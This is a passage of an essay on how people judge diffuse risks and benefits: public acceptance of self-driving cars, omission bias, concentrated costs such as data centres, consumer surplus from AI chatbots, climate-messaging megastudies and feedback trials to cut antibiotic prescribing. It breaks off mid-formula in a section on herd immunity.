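The public may not accept a self-driving car even if it is safer than the average driver. Shariff and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,745 Americans. Half said how much safer than the average driver a self-driving Uber or Lyft would have to be before they would ride in it, and the other half answered the same question about a human Uber or Lyft driver. Only 11 per cent would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 per cent safer than average.

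Participants also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66 per cent. Most drivers can be safer than average, because a few bad drivers can cause a large share of crashes. If a tenth of drivers caused half of all crashes, the other nine-tenths would crash 44 per cent less than average. But in a second survey, 896 people estimated what percentage of drivers they were safer than, and the median answer was 76. Accurate answers from a representative group would have a median of 50.

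People who thought they drove more safely wanted driverless cars to be safer, so Shariff and colleagues tested whether correcting people's view of their own driving would lower that standard. They told about half of 1,925 online participants that most people overrate their own abilities, including their driving. This lowered participants' average rating of their own driving from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. It also lowered the standard they set for human drivers, but had no detectable effect on the one they set for driverless cars. Across the experiment, people wanted a human driver to be safer than 68 per cent of drivers and a driverless car to be safer than 79 per cent. Overconfidence therefore doesn't explain most of the higher standard for driverless cars.

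Another method infers the level of safety people want from the risks they accept, rather than asking them to name a threshold. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people in China whether each of a series of risks was acceptable, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. Some participants judged ordinary cars and others self-driving cars. The comparison was between the risk levels that equal shares of the two groups accepted. *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, by Liu, Wang and Vincent, added 549 people in South Korea. There, half of participants accepted about 10 deaths a year per million people from human drivers, but only 2.2 from self-driving cars. Averaged over several levels of acceptance, people wanted self-driving cars to be 4.7 times as safe as human-driven ones in China and 5.5 times as safe in South Korea.

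In a further experiment, 120 South Koreans imagined a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. They found its risk as acceptable as another group had found the risk of an ordinary taxi, but they still felt more fear and dread about the self-driving taxi.

Human drivers had 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo's cars, so on city streets the cars roughly meet this standard. For injuries rather than deaths, the ratios were lower, at 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China. Yet Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, found that American drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis while Waymo was building its safety record. Either most drivers do not know about the record or safety statistics do little to reassure them.

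People who answer questions about acceptable road deaths may be describing the roads they would like to have. Half of the South Koreans surveyed would accept a death rate no higher than an eighth of their country's actual rate, even from human drivers, yet South Koreans continue to drive.

British surveys suggest a lower threshold. In *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, Suraci reports that 37 per cent of 1,000 people asked in December 2024 would use an automated car as safe as a competent and careful human driver, 57 per cent would use one slightly safer, and about three-quarters would use one much safer. In a second survey in February 2025, support for introducing the cars widely was almost twice as high if they would cut deaths and serious injuries by 10 per cent as if they would leave them unchanged. These are stated intentions too, but they count against Shariff and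 colleagues' suggestion that companies may be wrong to promote the cars on safety.

The British respondents also underestimated the problem that the cars might solve. Road crashes killed or seriously injured 29,711 people in the UK in 2023, but the average guess was 11,402. Someone who believes the lower figure will value any percentage cut in casualties at 38 per cent of its true size, even before sympathy, trust or incentives affect their judgement.

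### Whether a higher standard is a mistake

If driverless cars did all the driving in the United States and killed 10 per cent fewer people than human drivers, they would save about 3,700 lives a year. Shariff and colleagues cite a 2017 RAND study which estimated that introducing the cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they were almost perfect. The cars would start saving lives sooner, and they would improve faster with more experience on the road.

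However, a regulator can have good reasons to require driverless cars to be safer than the average human driver. The average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and a sober passenger may compare the car with a sober driver. If careful drivers have half as many injury crashes as the average, Waymo's advantage over them is 64 per cent, compared with 82 per cent over the average driver. One software fault can also affect thousands of cars on the same day, whereas human drivers mostly make mistakes independently. And a bad early crash could put people off the technology for years, which would lead to more deaths later.

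Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes workshops in Leicester, Stirling and Norfolk where members of the public broadly accepted this standard once they understood that it was higher than that of the average driver. They distrusted safety information straight from manufacturers and wanted an independent body to check it. Their doubts about the source of the evidence do not show that people undervalue a reduction in crashes.

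Trust also seems to matter more than fear when people judge whether a risk is acceptable. When Liu, Wang and Vincent told 292 Chinese students that a taxi was exactly as safe as the average driver, those who imagined a self-driving taxi reported much more fear and somewhat less trust. Only the lower trust explained why they found the risk less acceptable.

### Harm caused and harm allowed

People tend to judge harm from action more severely than equal or greater harm from inaction, which psychologists call omission bias. For example, they may judge a death caused by a driverless car more severely than the deaths in ordinary crashes that continue when a regulator keeps driverless cars off the road.

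*Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) summarises Baron and Ritov's best-known test of omission bias, from 1990. Participants imagined that flu would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and that a vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children itself. They gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Any rate below 10 in 10,000 makes the child safer, but most people answered well below 9. These reluctant participants averaged about 5, and some would accept no risk at all.

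If a disease kills 10 in 10,000 children, someone who accepts a vaccine only if it kills no more than 5 in 10,000 gives a death it prevents half the weight of a death it causes. That person would refuse a vaccine that kills 6 in 10,000. Among a million children, 1,000 would die if none were vaccinated and 600 if all were, so refusing the vaccine would lead to 400 more deaths. The same weighting would require self-driving cars to be twice as safe as human drivers, which is less than half the safety level that respondents required in the Chinese and South Korean surveys.

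Participants became much less reluctant to vaccinate when they learned that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of flu anyway. The people killed by driverless cars will mostly be different from those whom human drivers would have killed, so each victim's family can say that the technology killed someone who was not otherwise in danger.

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, dispute the vaccine results. When they balanced the risks of the disease and the vaccine, a clear majority of their 103 students and 192 other adults chose to vaccinate. They attribute the earlier result partly to how the researchers measured reluctance, and argue that people choose the option they expect to regret least, whether that is getting the vaccine or risking the disease.

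The evidence for omission bias is better for blame than for decisions. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) pooled 21 samples and found an effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide confidence interval (0.14 to 0.77). The effect was stronger for moral judgement and blame than for decisions. FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* records a successful 313-person replication of an experiment on how wrong people think harmful acts and omissions are. In *When taking action means accepting responsibility* (2021), parents with a stronger omission bias gave vaccination a lower priority, because they expected to feel more to blame for a side effect than for a disease they had failed to prevent.

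Officials care a great deal about blame. An official who approves a car that kills a child may have to face the parents at a hearing, but nobody will confront one who delays a car that would have saved ten children. The experiments tested the public, not regulators, so extending their results to officials is an inference. It would hold even for an official who had no omission bias and only expected others to have it.

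People may judge companies that advertise safety more harshly when their products fail. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments by Koehler and Gershoff in which people awarded larger punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. Participants also preferred a vaccine that failed 2 per cent of the time to one that failed 1 per cent of the time but had a 0.01 per cent chance of causing harm itself.

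### Concentrated costs and dispersed benefits

Widely spread benefits can be neglected even if voters and officials judge them correctly, because the people who would gain may not organise to lobby for them. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups usually fail to pursue a shared interest because each member can free-ride on the others' lobbying. Small groups organise more easily because one member may gain enough to cover the cost of lobbying. Large groups can succeed if they offer something that only members receive, such as a union's legal help.

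The political scientist James Q. Wilson applied the distinction between concentrated and widely spread effects to both the costs and the benefits of a policy, which gives four kinds of politics.

| | Benefits concentrated | Benefits dispersed |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs concentrated** | Two organised groups fight (interest-group politics) | Opponents organise, and the policy needs a champion (entrepreneurial politics) |
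| **Costs dispersed** | Beneficiaries organise and meet little resistance (client politics) | Few people lobby either way (majoritarian politics) |

Safer roads benefit many people, but the burden of making them safer can fall on a few companies or workers. Professional drivers, whose jobs are at stake, have unions to represent them, but the people whom driverless trucks might spare from crashes do not. In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill, backed by the Teamsters union, to require a trained human in heavy driverless trucks, though Governor Newsom vetoed it.

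Wilson thought policies whose benefits are spread across many people could still pass. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) attacked American carmakers over safety, and General Motors made him famous by having him investigated. Congress passed a law on vehicle safety standards in 1966, even though the drivers it protected had never organised.

The benefits and costs of data centres are distributed in a similar way. Suppose a data centre gives each of 100 million AI users a service worth 1 dollar a year more than they pay for it, and costs each of 2,000 local residents 5,000 dollars a year in higher bills, noise and lost property value. The users gain 100 million dollars a year and the residents lose 10 million. But no user will travel to a planning meeting for a dollar, and many of the residents will attend.

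The company that wants to build also has a great deal at stake, so Wilson's scheme predicts a fight between two organised groups. Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026, although the richer side might have been expected to win. A company can advertise in a town, but neither it nor its users elsewhere can vote there. Companies should therefore do better in state legislatures, where the residents of any one town are a small minority.

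One town's refusal barely affects access to AI, but if every town refuses, AI becomes scarcer or more expensive for everyone. In the example, charging each user 10 cents a year would raise enough to compensate every resident in full. Some residents might still refuse, perhaps because they object to AI itself, without necessarily undervaluing its benefits. If the computing in the building also degrades public knowledge, the 100 million dollars leaves out part of the cost.

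### Gains that national accounts miss

Many of AI's benefits go to people who pay little or nothing for them. Economists measure these benefits as consumer surplus, the difference between the most that people would pay for something and its price. Gross domestic product (GDP) mostly counts what people pay, so it misses the surplus.

Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an estimate by Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson that Americans gained about 97 billion dollars in consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google together took in about 7 billion dollars from it in the United States. An official who looked only at those companies' revenue would have counted about 7 per cent of the combined revenue and consumer surplus.

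*What is Generative AI Worth?* puts the surplus at 116 billion dollars in 2025 and 172 billion in 2026. Representative samples of American adults chose between keeping access to AI chatbots and giving it up for a month in exchange for money. In 2026 the average user would have needed 124.50 dollars to give it up. Multiplying that by 115 million adult users and 12 months gives the 172 billion.

The median user valued chatbots at only $11.40. If every user valued them at that amount, the total would be about $16 billion, so most of the estimated surplus goes to a minority who value them highly. People who doubt that AI does much for ordinary people may be describing how little the typical user gains.

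The method also measures how much one person values keeping a product while everyone else keeps theirs. As the TikTok experiment showed, people may demand payment to give up a product they would rather nobody had. If some users need chatbots mainly to keep up with colleagues or classmates, the estimated surplus overstates what society gains.

Driverless cars also raise doubts about who benefits. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites research in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated cars more favourably than regular drivers did. Pedestrians and cyclists gain safety without giving up control of a car, while taxi drivers may lose their livelihoods. The total number of injuries avoided does not settle whether that exchange is fair.

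### Benefits that companies can sell

Companies have no reason to discount a benefit they can charge for. Waymo can sell a safer ride, and it publishes a detailed count of avoided crashes, which helps it win customers and permits. No company has a comparable reason to count the people its chatbot has misinformed. Wealthy companies therefore often publicize AI's diffuse benefits but not its diffuse harms.

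A company still has too little incentive to provide benefits that it cannot charge for. By the reasoning that applies to harms, a company that can charge for a tenth of the good it does will do about a tenth of the ideal amount. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists account for about a fifth of the injury crashes that Waymo reports avoiding, and none of them pays a fare. Yet the cars reduce injury crashes with pedestrians by 93 per cent, which is more than they reduce crashes in general. An injured pedestrian can sue, and a regulator can withdraw a permit, so the company has reason to protect people who are not its customers.

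Companies may withhold safety information even when it would benefit many people. American companies must report crashes involving their automated cars to the federal government, but not how many miles the cars have driven. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies do not publish their mileage. Mileage figures would help passengers choose a safe service and regulators spot a dangerous one, but a company with a poor record would lose customers by releasing them.

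## What has changed judgements about climate risk

Climate change resembles AI's diffuse effects in that it harms billions of people and one person's restraint does little to reduce it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make people take it more seriously. In recent experiments with thousands of participants, a few minutes of reading and writing changed what people said and, less often, what they did. The results also count against the popular view that people neglect climate change because it feels far away.

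### Most people already see it as near

*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) is a systematic review that found little evidence for the idea that people neglect climate change because it seems distant. In opinion polls, most people say that climate change is happening now and close by. People who see it as more distant do not necessarily do less about it, and making it seem closer does not reliably lead people to do more. According to the review, policymakers who assume otherwise may design campaigns that do not work.

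About 40 per cent of Americans report little or no effect of climate change on their community and expect little in the next 30 years, so a campaign about local damage might tell them something new. But the perceived distance of climate change is hard to alter. *Whose house is on fire; when will we fail?* (Seger, Burkardt and colleagues, 2026) found that attempts to make it seem closer in time or in social terms had inconsistent effects. Construal-level theory, which inspired many campaigns of this kind, has also done poorly in replications.

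### A tournament in 63 countries

Studies of different messages are hard to compare because they use different audiences and questions. A megastudy, or intervention tournament, avoids this by testing many interventions on the same outcomes in one experiment.

In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published a megastudy of 11 short online exercises with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer raised belief in it by 2.3 per cent, more than any other exercise. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised support for climate policy the most, by 2.6 per cent. Provoking negative emotions raised willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1 per cent.

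Participants could also work through tedious maths worksheets, and in exchange the researchers donated to a tree-planting organisation. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of the interventions made people do more of this work, and several made them do less. Negative emotion, the best method for getting people to share posts, was among those that reduced the work they did. Perhaps people who had just read something distressing had little patience for sums, or felt that sharing a post was enough of a contribution.

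### Imagining a bad future

Sinclair and colleagues ran a tournament in 2024 comparing 17 exercises among 7,624 American adults. Some exercises related climate change to participants or people they knew, some had them think about the future, and some told them how much good their actions could do. Participants then said whether they intended to do more or less of 12 actions, such as eating vegan meals, volunteering or donating. They also rated how much each action would help if many people took it, and how willing they were to share news articles and petitions.

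Imagining oneself in a bad future that climate action could have prevented strengthened intentions to act the most, closely followed by writing a letter to a child. The first exercise made people angrier, more afraid and more aware of the risk, while the letter made them angrier but also more hopeful and determined. None of the exercises that dealt mainly with the future made climate change feel closer, which suggests that such exercises can work without making the risk feel closer. In the As-If Machine experiments, by contrast, writing about one's own life did have that effect.

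Telling people how much their actions would help was less useful than one might expect. Thirteen of the 17 exercises made people rate climate-friendly actions as more effective. But intentions did not change after either version of a carbon-footprint exercise, which the US Environmental Protection Agency and the World Wildlife Fund promote, or after two versions of an exercise on how much each action reduces emissions.

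The best way to encourage sharing was to have people write a comment on why a news headline mattered to someone they knew. This raised intentions to share by 16 per cent, without the backfire that Vlasceanu's team had seen.

All of these results concern intentions. Sinclair and colleagues also left out people who denied climate change or its human causes, and their sample leaned liberal. The exercises therefore show how to move people who already agree, but give little evidence about anyone else.

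### Telling people that protest works

Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy*, focused on collective action and measured some real behaviour. They invited experts to propose exercises and chose 16 of the 60 proposals with the help of an advisory board that did not know who had written each one. They added the letter to a future generation as a benchmark. The 31,324 participants, all American residents, either spent about five minutes on one of the 17 exercises or watched a video on tying knots.

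Participants could then try to raise public awareness by signing up for climate groups' newsletters, sharing a United Nations video, or committing to talk about climate change and join a march. They could also sign a petition, support climate-friendly politicians, write to their representative, donate money, or commit to leaving a bank that finances fossil fuels. The researchers delivered the letters and paid the donations.

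The most consistently effective exercise was a quiz on whether sharing a video, writing to an official, giving money and marching could help to fight climate change. Participants who doubted the value of a donation saw the word "Wrong!" and then an explanation. Participants also read about the Sunrise Movement, an activist group that the exercise credited with advancing climate policy through the Inflation Reduction Act. Finally, they recalled or imagined making a friend through climate action, and read that taking part could make them happier.

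This raised scores for public awareness by 10 percentage points and for political advocacy by 6. An exercise about keeping America's natural wonders pure and sacred raised financial advocacy the most, by 6 points. Correcting people's beliefs about how climate change affects prices, jobs and health care had the largest effect on commitments to fly less and eat less beef, also 6 points. None of these top results was significantly better than the runner-up.

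The 10 points are an average of four answers:

$$\text{awareness} = \frac{\text{newsletter} + \text{video} + \text{conversation} + \text{march}}{4}$$

Signing up for the newsletter and sharing the video each count as 0 or 1. The other two outcomes are commitments rated from "definitely not" to "definitely yes", which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who moved both commitments up by 20 points, but neither signed up nor shared the video, would raise their score by the full 10 points. So the gain does not mean that 10 more people in every hundred acted.

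The commitment figures also overstate people's willingness to act. In the control group, 65 per cent counted as likely to attend a climate march, but many of them were probably lukewarm. In a follow-up experiment by Goldwert's team, people who had seen only the knot video rated their intention to march at about 36 out of 100 on average.

That experiment, with 1,986 new participants, also tested the two halves of the quiz separately. Some people read only that climate action works, some thought only about its emotional rewards, and some did both. Neither half alone significantly increased people's intention to march, but together they raised it by 8.5 points. Adding a writing task did not raise it further.

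Free-riding is one possible explanation. People who stay at home also benefit from a successful march, but only those who turn up get the friendship and enjoyment, much as only members get a union's legal help. The exercise may therefore have worked by giving people a private reason to contribute to a shared goal. This could also explain why Sinclair and colleagues found that information about impact had so little effect, although their messages dealt mostly with the emissions that individuals could save, which is a different kind of efficacy.

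The quiz may instead have worked because participants could easily guess the answer the researchers wanted. The quiz told them that sharing, writing, donating and marching work, and the researchers then asked them to do those things. Goldwert and colleagues note that many of the best exercises explicitly mentioned collective action, and suggest varying this on its own in future work.

Several popular approaches had no measurable effect on any of the four scores. These included stressing the extra benefits of climate policy for health and growth, reminding Americans of their country's share of past emissions, and showing that politicians of both parties had backed climate measures.

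### Letters, donations and party

Two of the outcomes were real actions, and a different exercise had the largest effect on each. Among people who saw no message, 41 per cent wrote to their representative. An exercise that described environmental protection as patriotic multiplied the odds of writing by 1.27, raising the share to about 47 per cent. That is one extra letter for every 17 people who did the exercise, which took them roughly 80 minutes in total. Some participants wrote against climate action, but the result was almost the same when the researchers counted only letters in favour.

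The purity exercise increased donations the most, raising the average by 7 per cent of the largest possible amount. The research team supplied the money, so it was easier for participants to give away than their own.

The purity exercise also produced the largest gain among Republicans, 7 points on financial advocacy. Most of the other exercises had limited effects on them, and Goldwert and colleagues suggest that Republicans may resist messages that seem ideological. The evidence for this is weak. Each exercise had about 360 Republicans and 560 Democrats, so an effect of the same size would be harder to detect among Republicans. Goldwert and Vlasceanu also report, in the supplement to *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, that the exercises' effects did not differ significantly by party on any of the four scores, though their tests cover all the exercises together and could miss a difference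 in one of them. Still, there is better evidence that the purity message worked among Republicans than that the other messages didn't.

### Dropouts and the two-week follow-up

The knot video seems to have bored people, as 39 per cent of the control group did not finish the outcome questions, compared with 27 per cent of those who took the winning quiz, according to the supplement. The study would overstate the quiz's effect if the people who stayed for the quiz but would have abandoned the video were unusually keen on climate action, and understate it if they were unusually indifferent.

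Goldwert and Vlasceanu calculated how much this could matter by assuming each extreme in turn. The quiz's 10-point gain in awareness could then be anywhere from 1 to 15 points, and its effect on political advocacy anywhere from a 5-point loss to a 12-point gain. The purity exercise's effect on financial advocacy was more robust, at between 2 and 14 points. These ranges are worst cases, and when the researchers instead reweighted participants by their background, the original ranking hardly changed.

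Nobody knows how long the effects lasted. Two weeks later the team contacted everyone again, and 8,161 people answered, about a quarter of the sample. Their answers showed no significant difference between any exercise and the control group. But the researchers expected only 7 to 53 per cent of the original effects to survive that long, and with so few respondents they had at best a 62 per cent chance of detecting even the largest remaining effect.

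The follow-up analysis also appears to adjust for each person's score in the first survey, which was taken after the exercise and so already includes any effect the exercise had. If the quiz had raised someone's score and the gain had lasted, the adjustment would hide it. The follow-up is therefore poor evidence of whether the effects faded or lasted.

### Which outcomes moved

The table sets out the most successful exercise for each kind of outcome.

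| Outcome | Most successful exercise | Gain | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer | 2.3% | 63 countries |
| Policy support | Letter to a future generation | 2.6% | 63 countries |
| Willingness to share information | Negative emotion | 12.1% | 63 countries |
| Willingness to share news | Commenting on why it matters to others | 16% | Sinclair and colleagues |
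| Public awareness score | Collective success and its rewards | 10 points | Goldwert and colleagues |
| Letters to representatives | Patriotism | about 6 points | Goldwert and colleagues |
| Worksheets for tree planting | None | none, and some losses | 63 countries |

Belief in climate change shifted little, perhaps because most participants already believed in it. Sharing, which is easy, increased more. Performance on the most laborious task did not improve at all, though participants did write more letters, which also takes effort.

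The figures of 12.1 for sharing and 2.3 for belief do not show that sharing is five times as easy to change, because a percentage can describe a move along a scale, a change in the share of people who act, or growth relative to a starting point. In Goldwert's control group, 16 per cent of people shared the video. A rise to 18 per cent would be a gain of 2 points, or of 12.5 per cent.

Gains of the same number of points can differ in standardised size. Three of the winning gains in Goldwert's tournament were about 6 points, but the standardised effect $d$ was 0.16 for political advocacy, 0.21 for financial advocacy and 0.26 for lifestyle commitments, because people's answers varied most on political advocacy.

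Results can also change from one tournament to the next. Writing a letter to a future generation raised policy support more than the other interventions tested across 63 countries, yet it had no detectable effect on political advocacy in Goldwert's study. Both results can be right, because supporting a policy in a survey is different from signing a petition.

None of the three tournaments measured the priority people give climate change by asking them to weigh it against prices or health care. Participants took part online, many as paid members of survey panels, whereas campaigners reach people who are doing something else and can scroll past.

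### Living through extreme weather

Storms and heatwaves affect everyone in their path, including people who would not complete a survey. If a lack of vivid personal experience were holding back support for climate policy, people who have lived through a disaster should support it much more than others do.

Cologna, Meiler and colleagues (2025) tested whether people in countries more exposed to extreme weather are more supportive of climate policy. Their paper, *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*, covers 71,922 people in 68 countries. They estimated the share of each country's population that had faced floods, heatwaves, droughts and four other kinds of extreme weather over recent decades. For five of the seven kinds, greater exposure did not go with greater support. Support was higher where wildfires were more common and lower where heavy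 rain was, but neither pattern held up in further checks.

People who attributed worse weather in their country to climate change did support climate policy more. This may mean that people draw political conclusions from a flood only if they connect it to climate change. But people who already favour climate policy may also be quicker to blame climate change for a flood, as Cologna and colleagues acknowledge. Their data record exposure only for whole countries, so they don't show whether a particular respondent's house was flooded.

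People can easily support a climate policy that asks little of them. In the same survey, 82 per cent of respondents very much supported protecting forests and land, while 22 per cent very much supported higher taxes on foods that cause high emissions.

*Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure* (Wyss, Guizar Rosales and colleagues, 2026) examined individual behaviour more directly. In the experiment, 1,451 Americans each made 30 choices between two options, usually one that paid more and one that caused lower carbon emissions. The amounts averaged 60 cents. For one randomly chosen decision, the researchers paid the bonus and made the effect on emissions real by buying and retiring carbon certificates. Participants had to move the mouse over a box to see what an option would pay or emit, so the researchers could measure how long they looked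 at each.

The odds of choosing the climate-friendly option were about twice as high for Democrats as for Republicans, and Democrats spent relatively more time on the carbon figures. Official records of extreme weather in a participant's county over the previous month did not predict more attention to carbon or more climate-friendly choices.

Participants' own accounts of the weather did predict both, but those accounts differed from the records. Extreme weather had struck the counties of 48 per cent of Republicans and 43 per cent of Democrats, yet Democrats reported experiencing more of it. People who worry about the climate may notice and remember storms that others forget. This would explain why *A meta-analysis of the relationship between climate change experience and climate change perception*, by Xia, Ye and colleagues, found a stronger link between experience and awareness of climate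 change in studies that asked people about their experience than in studies of people whom disasters had actually affected.

Both studies complicate the case for campaigns that teach people to connect extreme weather with climate change. For floods, droughts and wildfires, Cologna and colleagues found that exposure was associated with more support mainly among people who did not make the connection. Wyss and colleagues found a similar pattern for attention to carbon, and among people who made the connection strongly, exposure was associated with less attention. People who already blame climate change may have little room to become more concerned, or may prefer to avoid the subject.

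Studies that follow the same people over time can better separate the effect of extreme weather from the traits of people who tend to remember it. Visconti and Young (2024), in *The effect of different extreme weather events on attitudes toward climate change*, surveyed Americans three times and compared storms, floods, fires and hurricanes. Only fires had an effect, and it was small. Sansone (2026), in *Come Rain or Shine*, used a long-running British household survey and found that extreme heat raised concern by about 3 per cent, but that this faded within two to three months. Repeated exposure over several years lowered concern. One possible reason is that people get used to the heat, much as Twitter users stopped remarking on unusual cold.

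Disasters can change what people do without changing how much they worry. *Wildfire exposure and political participation in Africa* cites evidence that extreme weather in Europe increased both concern and votes for green parties, and that large fires in California slightly raised support for pro-environmental groups. In Africa, survey respondents exposed to wildfires were no more concerned about weather hazards or interested in environmental issues, but they were more likely to vote, contact local officials, attend community meetings and raise problems with others. People whose village has just burned have specific things to ask of officials, and they can ask at community meetings. American opinion on AI is nearly the reverse, since people are highly concerned about it but give it low priority.

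## What has changed judgements about shared health risks

Most climate experiments record what people say they will do. Public health researchers can often measure behaviour or its effects, using prescription counts from pharmacies and satellite measurements of smog. Antibiotic resistance, infectious disease, dirty air and second-hand smoke all depend on choices that each harm or protect other people a little. Governments and researchers have tried to change those choices with public messages, feedback to the few people who decide, published measurements, and laws. Feedback has the strongest evidence, although its effects are small. Laws seem to have changed behaviour and opinion the most, but researchers have tested them much less carefully.

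### A letter to doctors who prescribe a lot

Every course of antibiotics gives resistant bacteria a chance to outlive other bacteria and spread. Antibiotics don't help a patient with a cold, because viruses cause colds, but a prescription may reassure the patient and lets the doctor move on to the next appointment. The harm falls on whoever later catches an infection that the drug no longer cures. *Prevention of antibiotic resistance* cites figures from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the British health service. In these figures, nine in ten general practitioners feel under pressure to prescribe antibiotics, and 97 per cent of patients who ask for them get them.

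Hallsworth, Chadborn and colleagues (2016), in *Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics*, tested a cheap way to reduce antibiotic prescribing. They identified 1,581 English practices whose prescribing was in the top fifth for their area and chose half of them at random. In September 2014 England's Chief Medical Officer wrote to every GP in the chosen practices, telling them that 80 per cent of practices in their area prescribed fewer antibiotics per head. The letter suggested advising patients on looking after themselves, offering a delayed prescription, and discussing the problem with colleagues.

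Over the next six months, pharmacies dispensed 127 antibiotic items per 1,000 patients at practices that got the letter and 131 at the others, a difference of 3.3 per cent. That is about 73,000 fewer items, or 23 per doctor, less than one a week. Printing and postage cost £4,335, or six pence for each prescription avoided. Almost all of the reduction was in penicillins and macrolides, which doctors often prescribe for coughs and sore throats that don't need them. The gap showed no sign of shrinking until the other practices received the letter in April.

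The same trial also tested a message to the public. In December the researchers randomised the practices again and sent posters and leaflets to 777 of them. Interviews with mothers and GPs had suggested that patients would respond best to a warning about how resistance could harm them personally. The materials did not reduce prescribing. Between December and March the rate was 135 items per 1,000 patients in practices with the posters and 134 in the rest, and in the first month it was almost 3 per cent higher with the posters. Waiting-room posters are much weaker than a national television campaign, so the result is weak evidence about campaigns in general. But the trial allowed a rare comparison between a message to the public and feedback to the GPs who decide what to prescribe, in the same practices and winter and on the same outcome.

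Hallsworth and colleagues counted prescriptions but did not ask GPs what they thought, so nobody knows whether the letter changed anyone's judgement of antibiotic resistance. It could probably reduce prescribing without doing so. English GPs had presumably heard about resistance many times, but few had known how their own practice compared with others. A GP who learns from the government's most senior doctor that they prescribe more than their peers has a private reason to prescribe less. Because every letter had the same sender and included both the comparison and practical advice, the trial cannot separate their effects.

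The effect was also small nationally, because the letters went only to the heaviest prescribers. The researchers estimated that sending one to all of them would cut antibiotic use across the country by 0.85 per cent, compared with the government's target at the time of 4 per cent.

### What was left when the feedback stopped

In a trial published in *JAMA* in 2016, Daniella Meeker and colleagues tested three ways to reduce unnecessary antibiotic prescribing among 248 clinicians in Boston and Los Angeles. For 18 months, some clinicians saw other treatments suggested on screen, some had to write a justification for each antibiotic, and some received a monthly email comparing them with the colleagues who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics. Some had more than one of these and some had none. Unnecessary prescribing fell in every group, including the control group, but it fell significantly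 further with written justification and with peer comparison.

*Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, describes the year after the researchers withdrew all three interventions. The table shows the share of visits for respiratory infections that led to an unnecessary antibiotic prescription in each group, and how far that share was below the control group's.

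| Group | When the trial ended | A year later | Gap when the trial ended | Gap a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% | | |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% | 6.8 points | 3.0 points |
| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% | 8.1 points | 1.6 points |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% | 9.4 points | 5.5 points |

After a year, only the peer comparison group was still significantly better than the control group. It had kept nearly three-fifths of its raw gap with the control group, while the justification group had kept a fifth. The significance tests also adjusted for the overlap between groups. The researchers suggest that clinicians noticed at once when the on-screen prompts disappeared, whereas those who had compared themselves with colleagues may have come to see careful prescribing as part of who they were. That would be a change in judgement, though nobody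 measured it directly.

Most other follow-ups also found that some of the effect lasted. *Persistence of Social Norms Feedback on Postsurgery Opioid Prescribing Behavior* reports that surgical teams who had received comparisons of their opioid prescribing still prescribed less a year after the comparisons stopped, by almost the same margin. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* found a "moderately sustained" reduction in 28 primary care practices. *Long-term outcomes of an educational intervention to reduce antibiotic prescribing* reports that gains in one county in rural China held for 12 months after the trial's activities ended, but doctors there had also been given guidelines, peer-review meetings and training in talking to patients.

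Two other studies found no clear effect from interventions like these. In an American pilot of the same three interventions, described in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, unnecessary prescribing fell from 24.7 to 5.2 per cent of visits in a year, but none of the interventions had a significant relationship with the fall. Every clinician had taken the same training module and knew about the study, and either could have been enough to cause the fall. Without a comparison group, the researchers might have credited the emails. In Switzerland, Lars Hemkens and colleagues sent feedback every three months for two years to half of the 2,900 primary care doctors who prescribed the most antibiotics. They reported in 2017 that prescribing had not detectably fallen in either year. The English letter may have worked better because it came from the Chief Medical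 Officer, or because it told doctors so bluntly that they were outliers, but no trial has settled this.

### Explaining whom a vaccine protects

Feedback suits problems in which a few thousand people make the decisions, but vaccination depends on millions. Each vaccinated person also protects others by making the disease less likely to spread, an effect called herd immunity. About a third of Americans in studies before the COVID-19 pandemic knew nothing about it, according to *The effect of herd immunity thresholds on willingness to vaccinate*. Explaining it could discourage vaccination, though, because people who learn that vaccinated neighbours protect the unvaccinated may decide to rely on that protection instead of getting vaccinated themselves.

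Betsch, Böhm and colleagues (2017), in *On the benefits of explaining herd immunity in vaccine advocacy*, built an experiment around that conflict. They invented two diseases and gave 2,107 people in seven countries the odds of catching each one, using the formula

$$p = 1 - \frac{1}{R_0\,(1-v)}$$

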